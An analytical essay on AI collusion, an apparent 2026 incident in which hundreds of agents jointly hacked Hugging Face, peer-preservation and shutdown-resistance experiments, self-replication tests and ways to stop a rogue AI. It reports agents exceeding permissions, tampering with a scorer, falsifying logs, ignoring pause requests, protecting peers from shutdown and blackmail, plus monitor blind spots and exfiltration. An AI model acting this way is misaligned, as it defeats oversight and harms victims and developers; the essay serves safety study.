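*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025), which restates an argument from Drexler's 2019 report, describes an organisation made of many specialised AI systems, none of which runs the whole project. Some compete to propose plans, and others compete to find problems with them. Humans use their advice to choose a plan, other AIs carry out small parts of it within a budget, and still others monitor the work and report to humans. The proposal doesn't require AIs that are ready to fight each other.

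The systems might collude to deceive the humans. Drexler argues that collusion is easy when there are few participants, when they are similar, when they can communicate freely, and when they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. Collusion is also easier if the plan can survive a few defectors. A designer can reverse all of these conditions by using many systems with different training and opposed tasks, limiting which systems can send messages to which others, and giving each system a single question without any memory of earlier ones. Drexler thinks ordinary engineering already favours most of these choices, since people who want reliable answers have good reason to ask several different systems and have others check the results.

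Suppose ten systems check a harmful plan, and each has an independent 20% chance of exposing it. All ten will stay silent only about 11% of the time. If they are copies that always behave alike, they will all stay silent 80% of the time. Drexler's approach can therefore work with AIs that are individually quite untrustworthy, as long as they don't all fail together. It also needs only one honest warning, whereas the aligned AIs in a balance of power have to be strong enough to win. But humans must be able to tell a correct warning from a false one and be willing to act on it.

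Commercial developers may not want AIs that work this way. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* points out that developers are training AIs to coordinate on coding projects too large for a single agent, and argues that it is unnatural to expect AIs to cooperate with humans but not with each other. Drexler could answer that writing software together is different from deceiving people together, and that he only needs to show that people can build systems that don't collude. That is a fair answer to the claim that collusion is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about companies that prefer AIs with long memories and free communication because they get more work done.

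### Deals that humans cannot join

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) says he thinks sufficiently advanced AIs would get around arrangements that set them against each other. He imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, and expects the twenty to cooperate with each other but not with humans. The superintelligences could examine each other's code to work out whether a promise was reliable. Humans couldn't take part because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

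A simple game shows how reading each other's code could help AIs cooperate. Two programs must each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Both do well if both cooperate, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If they can read each other's code first, a program can follow the rule "cooperate only with an exact copy of myself". Two such programs can safely cooperate, because a program written to cheat would have different code. AIs with different goals would need something more flexible, such as a way to prove that they will keep a particular agreement. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* starts from the theory of such programs and relaxes several of its assumptions. The work is meant to help reduce conflict between AIs, which would be good for humans who might be harmed by it, but being able to trust each other's agreements could also help AIs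 agree on a takeover.

Yudkowsky gives an example of how oversight of one AI by another could fail. An AI secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and its developers ask it to design some molecular machinery. Another AI, which secretly wants paperclips, checks the design. The designer could commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify the commitment, it has a reason to approve, even though the two AIs have never exchanged a message and want different things. Alternatively, the designer could include code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs, hidden so that the checker would see it but the humans would not.

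*AI 2027* includes a deal of this kind. The American and Chinese AIs tell their governments that they will design a new AI together, Consensus-1, to enforce a peace treaty, and the governments agree. Consensus-1 keeps the peace between the two countries, but its goals are a compromise between those of the two misaligned AIs. A balance between the superpowers lasts until their AIs agree to end it, and neither government can tell what the AIs have agreed to. If the AIs are strong enough together, they have a coordination DSA.

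Limits that AIs place on each other might not protect humans. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) makes this point in response to a Foresight Institute book, which expresses the hope that a variety of AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution. The AIs might cooperate voluntarily with each other and still act towards humans like a government that nobody can check.

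Yudkowsky's argument depends on AIs coordinating by reasoning about each other's code, which they may not be able to do for some time. The code of a neural network consists mostly of billions of numbers, and an AI might find it nearly as hard as a human would to read another AI's goals from them. Yudkowsky says only that playing AIs against each other stops working once they can coordinate this way. Before then, Drexler's restrictions could be quite effective. So the two disagree partly about what people could accomplish with AIs that are useful but can't yet coordinate this way, and whether there would be enough time to do it.

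### Whether humans could make deals too

Misaligned AIs have no particular loyalty to each other. Despite its title, *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* presents the hope that humans could take advantage of this. Humans decide where and in what conditions the AIs start running, so perhaps they could put them in situations where each AI does better by siding with humans than with another AI. This would require humans and AIs to be able to make agreements that each side expects the other to keep.

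*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) uses a standard theory of the causes of war to consider why agreements between humans and AIs might fail. War destroys resources, so both sides can usually do better by agreeing on a division beforehand. Suppose humans and AIs are competing for resources worth 100. A war would destroy 20, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80. Fighting is then worth 40 on average to each side, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40.

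The agreement can fail if each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. If both sides believe they have a 70% chance of winning, fighting seems worth 56 to each of them, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Goldstein thinks this mistake is especially likely between humans and AIs, because test scores don't translate into a chance of military victory and there has never been such a war to learn from. Many humans may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so see no reason to bargain with them.

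An agreement can also fail because one side can't commit to keeping it. Suppose humans have a 70% chance of winning a war today but will have only a 30% chance in a few years, so fighting now is worth more to them than fighting later. The AIs can promise humans a generous share, but once the AIs are stronger, they can threaten war and demand better terms. Unless the AIs can give humans enough in advance to make up for this, humans have reason to attack early. If the AIs expect that, they have reason to attack even earlier. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to rise quickly and sometimes in sudden jumps, which leaves less time to adjust an agreement gradually.

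Shutdown is unusually hard to bargain over because an agreement can itself shift power between humans and AIs. Agreeing to let humans keep an off-switch would weaken the AIs in every later dispute, and letting AIs improve themselves would make them stronger. Goldstein sees little room for compromise on self-improvement, because even limited permission shifts some power to the AIs.

He recommends measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and perhaps giving AIs a role in democratic institutions. The first recommendation seems to conflict with *The Polarity Problem*, where he and Kirk-Giannini wanted AIs to be less certain about each other's abilities. That paper assumes AIs can't bargain with each other, in which case uncertainty may discourage an attack. If they can bargain, uncertainty may instead prevent an agreement.

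Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs basic private-law rights, such as owning property and making contracts. An AI with property and customers could gain more from continued trade than from violence, and it could go to court if a human broke an agreement. They say these rights are "not a panacea" and that catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways. Goldstein's theory of war covers only AIs with roughly human power. He compares much stronger AIs to people stepping on anthills, who lose so little by fighting that they have no reason to bargain.

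In the discussion that Kokotajlo started, Davidson argued that humans might be better than AIs at making credible promises. Humans want to preserve their courts and laws, and can use them to guarantee payment. AIs planning a takeover intend to break the law and are already lying to humans, so they have less reason to trust each other. Revolutionaries often turn on one another for similar reasons. A single AI that accepted a human offer could also expose all the others.

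How much humans would have to offer an AI depends on what it wants. Suppose three AIs have a 60% chance of taking over together and would each get a third of the world's resources, so each can expect 20% on average. An AI that values every additional unit of resources equally would want humans to promise it more than 20%, and more still if it doubted they would keep the promise. An AI that values each additional unit less than the last would settle for less. If its satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, a reliable promise of just over 12% would be enough.

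Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, thought that no such deal could be genuine, because humans can't verify what a superintelligence intends or force it to keep its word. It would help them only until it no longer needed them. If they asked it for tools to check its honesty, it could build the tools to mislead them. In reply to a related worry, Davidson said that some evidence is simple enough for people to understand, such as proof that an AI tried to copy itself out of its developer's computers. Such evidence could help humans check one AI's report that another had betrayed them, even if they couldn't check the motives of the AI that reported it.

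Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher who supports offering deals to AIs, still doubted that such deals would reliably prevent a takeover. The AIs might arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after a takeover, so they wouldn't have to rely on each other's promises. He also thought it less than 50% likely that humans would credibly promise AIs a large share of all future resources, even if doing so could prevent a takeover.

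## Evidence on whether AI agents act together

Until July 2026, the debate over whether AIs would cooperate against humans rested mostly on theory and small experiments. That month, in the attack that Kapoor and Narayanan discuss, hundreds of OpenAI agents worked together for several days without permission to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

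### How a stuck agent's question became an attack

OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability, ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". Tens of thousands of agents were working at once, and OpenAI intended to keep them isolated from each other. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

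On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages where other agents would find them, and asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 had used it to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

They soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents had obtained the flag, so any of them could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and they expected an automated scorer to run such a check and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents began looking for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it.

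The attack grew out of this project, as agents looked for records on Hugging Face's servers that might show how the scorer worked. On 11 July, one agent found a way to read private data there. Over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in, and about 700 took part in all. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 of the systems that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained production passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories.

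The agents were fairly well organised. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. While it was active, this successor gave out about a tenth of all assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from it, directly or indirectly. Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically after cases of mistaken identity. The agents also developed rules for reserving shared tools and vetoing risky steps, but these often failed. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Some agents ignored requests to pause, or overwrote work that others were relying on.

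### Why agents joined, and what the others did

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or strengthening the group. The categories overlap, and the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully.

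Some agents did much more for the group than those figures suggest. An agent could learn how the scorer behaved only by submitting its own task, after which the system shut it down. It could arrange for the information to reach the board but could not benefit from it. Other experiments risked destroying the program an agent needed for its own task. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer, and several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. One reluctant agent went ahead after another agent argued that the result would "save hundreds".

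The volunteers often sacrificed little. Many had already seen a flag obtained by cheating, and believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did. One that still had a very large budget reasoned that its own prospects were probably near zero. Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to volunteer, so the volunteers must have had some concern for the others, or at least a habit of doing what they asked.

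Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until it received a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline in a message on the board. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part and another that carried on but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI quotes agents that left the board because they considered the hacking unethical.

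In one case an agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email evidently had some ethical limits, but oddly they had not stopped it from finding the stolen Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers.

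Wijk and colleagues searched their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. This is discouraging for Drexler's hope that a single honest warning could expose a conspiracy, since over a thousand agents knew about this one. He could fairly answer that his design gives some AIs the job of monitoring the rest and a direct way to reach people. The July agents had no such job or direct way to reach people. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

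### How it ended, and what the investigation left out

Around 01:30 on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI had classed as the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect some outside process ended the runs, since the agents had not been expecting it. As far as anyone can tell, the attack lost its coordinators largely by luck. Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the rest of the attack by locking out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were involved only on 20 July, after an alert the day before. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

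The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited them to seven questions and to events up to 13 July, which excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. It did not allow them to examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, so they could not test whether it behaved differently under other conditions.

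The investigators also had far too much to read, with roughly 1,300 transcripts that were often millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose copies had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and it once summarised a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. The investigators didn't catch it lying but weren't confident that they would have. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also falsified part of the record of its own actions. All the examples they found were small tests, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people. The number of messages is probably about right, because it comes largely from the board's own contents. The findings about the agents' goals and how rarely they tried to deceive humans are less certain.

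### One agent or many

The agents had no decisive strategic advantage (DSA) of any kind, since Hugging Face could stop the last of them by cancelling their access. But how they worked together suggests what kind of DSA a stronger group might have.

About 95% of the July agents were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* counts copies with a common origin as a single agent if they also want the same outcome for the world. Most of the July agents had a common origin, but it is doubtful that they wanted the same outcome, because most of them mainly wanted to pass their own tasks. The volunteers fit this definition better, because they put the group's success ahead of their own.

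For most of the agents, then, the attack looks like coordination among many agents with the same problem. In a much stronger group, this could amount to a coordination DSA. The agents probably cooperated more easily because they were copies. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense without context, perhaps because the sender and the reader were the same or similar models doing similar tasks. Agents from rival developers might need longer to understand and trust each other.

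There are also signs that agents' behavior is correlated. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Agents in training had left notes for each other since May, and Reuters, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reported that OpenAI agents had turned a German website into a bulletin board that spring. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from training in which models could delegate work to other agents and talk to them. Other developers also want agents that work in teams, so their models could easily pick up the same habit.

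AI agents have acted together in at least one case. Steptoe's *The agents that hacked Hugging Face left notes for each other* describes cybersecurity tests at AISI in which separate runs, most of them using Anthropic's Mythos 5, used a public code repository as a message board. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during internal evaluations, and that a Meta model had exploited a security flaw after a testing company accidentally gave it internet access. None of these accounts describes agents from different developers working together. The models misbehaved in similar ways because they had similar training and took similar tests. A correlation DSA (decisive strategic advantage) could begin in the same way if the systems were much more powerful and the stakes much higher.

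Copies of one model don't always end up on the same side, however. Import AI (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on mathematics problems. Some agents learned to cheat, and cheating suddenly spread through the group. Other agents tried to counter the cheaters but lacked the tools to stop them. This gives some support to the hope that AIs will check each other, even when their training is the same. It also suggests that AIs willing to oppose misconduct will achieve little unless people give them the power to stop it.

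### How close this was to a takeover

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, found the incident very alarming despite its modest goal. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* compares it with cases from six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or opened answer files. She writes that, relative to those, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting operation on their developer's own computers. In August, she expected agents to be capable of this within six months.

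She then imagines the agents recruiting each new model and weakening the systems meant to detect them, while the company hands over more and more of its work. By the time the agents control the company, governments and armies may also depend on its models, and the agents could seize power directly.

Her "50%" is an impression of how the agents behaved, not a measure of how much power they had. They were trying to pass a test, rarely seemed to think about deceiving people, and had no control over weapons, factories or money. Each later step in her account also requires people to keep supplying computers and trust. However, the project continued even though its aim was short-lived, because agents handed their work to successors when their runs were about to end. Gaining administrator access on an OpenAI cluster a few days later is also uncomfortably close to her first step. The July agents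 went to great lengths to deceive a scorer that didn't exist, and she worries that they could have put the same effort into deceiving the people who were supposed to be watching them.

### Models that protect other models

The July agents helped each other with a shared problem. An AI that oversees another might also protect it when neither has anything to gain. *Peer preservation in LLMs* tests this with GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, repeating an earlier experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues. In some scenarios, the model has to grade another agent's poor work, knowing that a low grade will lead to that agent's shutdown. In others, it has to clear a server that holds the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The researchers record whether the model being tested inflates the grade, disables the shutdown mechanism, behaves honestly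 only when watched, or copies the weights somewhere safe.

The experiments also vary what the model is told about its past dealings with the other agent, including a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. All five models favoured the other agent, generally more when the relationship had been good. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it acknowledged the conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning and gave a justification.

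The replication then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested this way did not protect the human significantly more or less than the AI, so they don't seem to be siding with AIs against people. The experiment also doesn't show coordination, because the agent under threat never asks for help. It does show that models from five different developers share a weakness as overseers. An AI trying to take over would benefit from their leniency whether or not they wanted it to succeed.

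Training may change the form of this weakness more than it removes it. In OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, the combined rate of all four kinds of misbehaviour fell only from 16.3% after the first stage of the training that follows basic text prediction to 15.1% at the end. Over the same period, copying the weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but behaving honestly only when watched rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. These figures cover only one model, and the researchers say that their main results confirm the direction of the original effect but not its size. For Gemini 3 Flash, their rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points.

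*Colosseum* (2026) tests collusion more directly. Several agents work on a joint task, and the researchers give two of them a secret channel without telling them to collude. They then compare the result with a group that has no such channel. The channel changed both the advantage the pair obtained and how collusive their messages looked to an AI judge. Both measures are useful because agents could discuss a plot without carrying it out, or cooperate without saying anything suspicious. The experiment is evidence about coordination, but an advantage in a shared task falls far short of power over people.

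### How often different models make the same mistake

If models from different developers tend to fail on the same problems, using one to check another gives less protection than it seems to. Researchers can measure this with multiple-choice tests by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. If each model picked at random from three wrong answers, they would agree a third of the time.

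*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models give the same wrong answer much more often than chance would explain. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. More accurate models also made more similar errors. If that continues, AI overseers will become less independent as they become more capable.

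The evidence on leading developers' models is more limited. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of them wrong. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared. But the sample was small, and the tendency to choose the same wrong answer was not statistically significant.

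*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of questions the majority vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer.

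These figures don't measure how likely it is that AIs from different developers would all seek power, because models can share a misconception about Colombian law without sharing any aims. The figures matter more for oversight. Drexler's approach needs just one AI to give a correct warning, and in this test one nearly always had the right answer. But people who didn't already know the law had no reliable way to tell that model from one that was wrong. Humans would face the same difficulty if one AI overseer out of fifteen reported a plot.

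## Stopping a single misaligned system

By definition, people cannot stop an AI with a unilateral decisive strategic advantage (DSA) if it tries to take over. The definition leaves open whether such a system will ever exist and how much warning there would be. The practical question is whether people could stop the AI earlier, while it still needs computers, money or cooperation that they can take away.

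Whether humans can stop a single misaligned AI depends largely on how far it has spread. At first it runs only on its developer's computers. Later it may copy itself onto other people's computers, and eventually it may control resources of its own, such as companies and data centres. At each step, more people have to act to shut it down, and they know less about where it is.

### While it runs only on its developer's computers

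Shutdown at this stage means ending every process that runs the model and cancelling the passwords and keys it uses. The developer can do this alone. If it refuses, the company that owns the data centre or a government could cut the power. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that unplugging one machine would not stop a powerful model, because it runs across many. But those machines are in known buildings with known owners, so a developer that fails is more likely to have noticed too late or hesitated than to have lacked the means.

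OpenAI changed its emergency procedure after the Hugging Face attack. An AI now monitors the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This should make them less hesitant, since they don't have to prove the danger is real before acting. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company wants severe cases to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown.

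The procedure helps only if the monitor raises an alarm. Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. According to Axios, the monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20, half of them. An AI that understood the monitor could deliberately choose one of those 20, so the monitor's blind spots may matter much more than its average detection rate. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which the company has fixed.

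Containment at this stage means restricting the AI's internet access, its credentials and the amount of data it can send out. Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. The AI could send out a complete copy in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limited outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take more than nine days, giving staff much longer to notice it.

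These restrictions fail if the AI gains control of the systems that impose them. A more ambitious AI with the administrator access that the July agents gained at OpenAI might turn off its monitor or falsify the records that staff rely on. Cutting the power would still work, but people may see no reason to do it if the AI hides its aims until it can win.

### Whether models resist being switched off

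Shutdown is much easier if the AI accepts it. An AI that always accepted shutdown would remain under human control even if it were strong enough to resist.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the most comprehensive test of whether AI models resist shutdown, run by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. They gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5 but was still 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

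Researchers at Google DeepMind thought ambiguous instructions explained the result, since the models were also told to finish the problems. When they told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. It did not return when they added that a more capable system would replace the model.

Thorstad concludes that the Palisade results are weak evidence that people would struggle to shut down an AI about to cause a catastrophe. He argues that nothing harmful was at stake in the test, it covered only one kind of task, clearer instructions reduced resistance, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. The last point holds only when the models were explicitly told to allow shutdown, because all three of the most capable models resisted without that instruction.

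The DeepMind results make it unlikely that these models resisted because they valued their own survival. But wanting to finish a task can be enough to make an AI resist shutdown. Clear instructions solve the problem for a model that cares about following them, but a misaligned AI with aims of its own may understand them and still have reason to ignore them.

Other experiments have produced resistance by raising the stakes for the model. In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers suggested that models that protect other models from shutdown may do so because of a general reluctance to harm other agents.

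There is also a theoretical argument that capable agents will resist shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will try to stop people from pressing its off button. Thorstad responds with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when he asks. An AI might likewise prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop. He adds that the proposed methods for building such agents considerably reduce their performance. A developer only weeks ahead of its competitors may be reluctant to accept that loss.

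### Once it has copied itself elsewhere

After an AI has copied itself onto other people's machines, its developer can no longer shut it down without help. Shutdown requires finding and removing every copy that could spread again, which involves others such as cloud companies, the owners of hacked computers and the police, often in several countries. Containment means making it harder for the remaining copies to reach new machines.

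Suppose the copies multiply at a rate *r* and people remove them at a rate *m*. The number of copies, *N*, then changes at a rate of (*r* − *m*)*N*, so it falls only if *m* is greater than *r*. If the copies would double every 10 days without interference, *r* is about 0.069 per day, and people would have to find and remove the average copy within 1/*r*, or about 14 days.

| Average time before people remove a copy | What happens to the number of copies | Time to get from 1,000 copies to one |
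|---|---|---|
| 20 days | Doubles every 36 days | Never |
| 14.4 days | Stays the same | Never |
| 10 days | Halves every 23 days | About 225 days |
| 5 days | Halves every 5 days | About 53 days |

Even when people are deleting copies faster than they spread, it can take months to delete them all, and if people stop with one copy left, it can become a thousand again in 100 days. The copies would spread more slowly as they ran out of vulnerable machines, but deletion would also slow down because people would find the best-hidden copies last.

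The number of responders also matters. Suppose they can remove at most 50 copies a day, however many copies exist. If the copies double every 10 days, they increase by about 7% a day, so the responders can reduce their number only while there are fewer than about 720. A team that could succeed in the first month might therefore be unable to keep up by the third.

AIs are getting much better at the technical side of self-replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) cites AISI's finding that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. In another 2025 evaluation, RepliBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on most of the separate skills needed, but nobody tested whether it could combine them. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria et al., 2025) still found significant obstacles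 to persistent replication, including models' difficulty retaining context.

By May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade had shown that models could break into a server, obtain its passwords, install a copy of a language model there and get the copy running. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the attempts in which it didn't refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of attempts. So did Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip. In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy carried out the next attack without human help.

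The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead of copying themselves. An escaped frontier model would first have to steal its own weights or find a substitute, and would then need much more powerful hardware. The servers were also easy targets, because each had one simple flaw and no other defences, and the researchers told the models where to find the flaw. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips.

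The weakness of the test servers is less reassuring after the July agents' attack on Hugging Face. Those agents got into a real company's systems, although they were looking for information, not somewhere to run copies of themselves. The combination of skills that a rogue AI would need no longer seems far-fetched.

How fast an AI could spread outside a laboratory is still very uncertain. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes in the Palisade tests, but the number of copies might take days or weeks to double if the AI also had to find new machines. Air and colleagues compare the copying time with the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, which is 10 days. If people detected copies at a steady rate, finding half within 10 days, and removed each one immediately, they would only just keep up with copies that double every 10 days. Large file transfers and unusual chip use could reveal the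 AI sooner, although companies that run AI often produce the same signs themselves.

There is less evidence that models would try to spread on their own. In 2024, METR described the threat as "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, it tried in 0.5% of trials. A person could also release a self-replicating AI on purpose, in which case it would matter much less whether the model would try to spread on its own.

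Companies have relaxed their rules on autonomous replication even as models have become more capable of it. Anthropic's safety policy once treated it as a reason to require stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI has moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of MIRI, considers how people might find and slow down the AI's copies. Investigators could trace internet addresses to particular machines. Cloud companies, banks and online job sites could check that their customers are real people, making it harder for the AI to rent computers or hire help. Public campaigns could ask people not to cooperate with it.

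Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward if the AI's copies run only in data centres, and rate the technology for restricting chips there as ready to use. If the AI has spread to personal computers, finding every copy may be effectively impossible. They also rate the technology for monitoring personal computers as poorly developed. People's ability to stop an escaped AI therefore depends heavily on how small a machine can run a dangerous model. They could lose that ability as developers make models more efficient, even if the AI became no better at hacking.

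The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should stop working unless their licence is renewed. This would let authorities disable stolen or smuggled chips without finding them. It would help less if a misaligned AI were running on a hacked server, because the owner would keep renewing the licence without knowing the AI was there. Axios adds that the mechanism would need protection against sophisticated tampering, and that countries would have to agree to put it in all cutting-edge chips.

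### Once it controls resources of its own

An AI may eventually no longer need to run secretly on other people's computers. It might pay for its own data centre through a company, employ people who don't know they work for an AI, and have lawyers to defend its property. It may then be easier to find, but shutting it down would mean seizing or destroying assets that other people might protect. Only governments could do this on a large scale, and they would have to act together if the assets were spread across several countries.

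Containment could now go beyond freezing bank accounts, since chip makers could refuse to supply the AI and electricity companies could disconnect it. These measures fail if one country continues to supply the AI, or if it can eventually produce what it needs without trading with people. Governments might also delay because they can't tell whether an AI or a hostile state is responsible. They could prepare for this with crisis exercises like those that *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes.

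In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers three last resorts that the United States could try quickly and alone. They are meant for an extreme case in which an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and imminently threatens humanity and the survival of the American government.

One way to stop a misaligned system would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much they would damage computers, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse and data centres may weaken it more. They would probably seriously damage power grids that people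 need to survive. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold, especially if the attack had to be global.

Shutting down the global internet would aim to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. The most practical method may be to disrupt the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because American organisations run nine of its twelve sets of root servers and the other three are in allied countries. However, other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly.

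Another method is to stop the largest network companies from directing traffic to each other. The United States would need to control nearly all of them, and most are probably based abroad. Physically disconnecting the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, but the AI might find other routes through private networks and satellites.

Vermeer stresses that even a successful internet shutdown would not remove any copies of the AI, and that people would have to hunt for them without the internet. In the illustration with rates *r* and *m*, the shutdown might reduce both. Copies would spread more slowly, but if people's ability to find them fell even more, the shutdown would help the AI. A shutdown would also badly disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services.

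The last option is to release specialised AI against the rogue one. Some programs, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Others would hunt for its copies and delete them. Vermeer considers this more promising than the other options but highly speculative. Tight human control may leave the hunters too limited to win, but giving them enough freedom to win might create a new danger. They would at least have an advantage in hardware, since people could give them entire data centres while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could steal.

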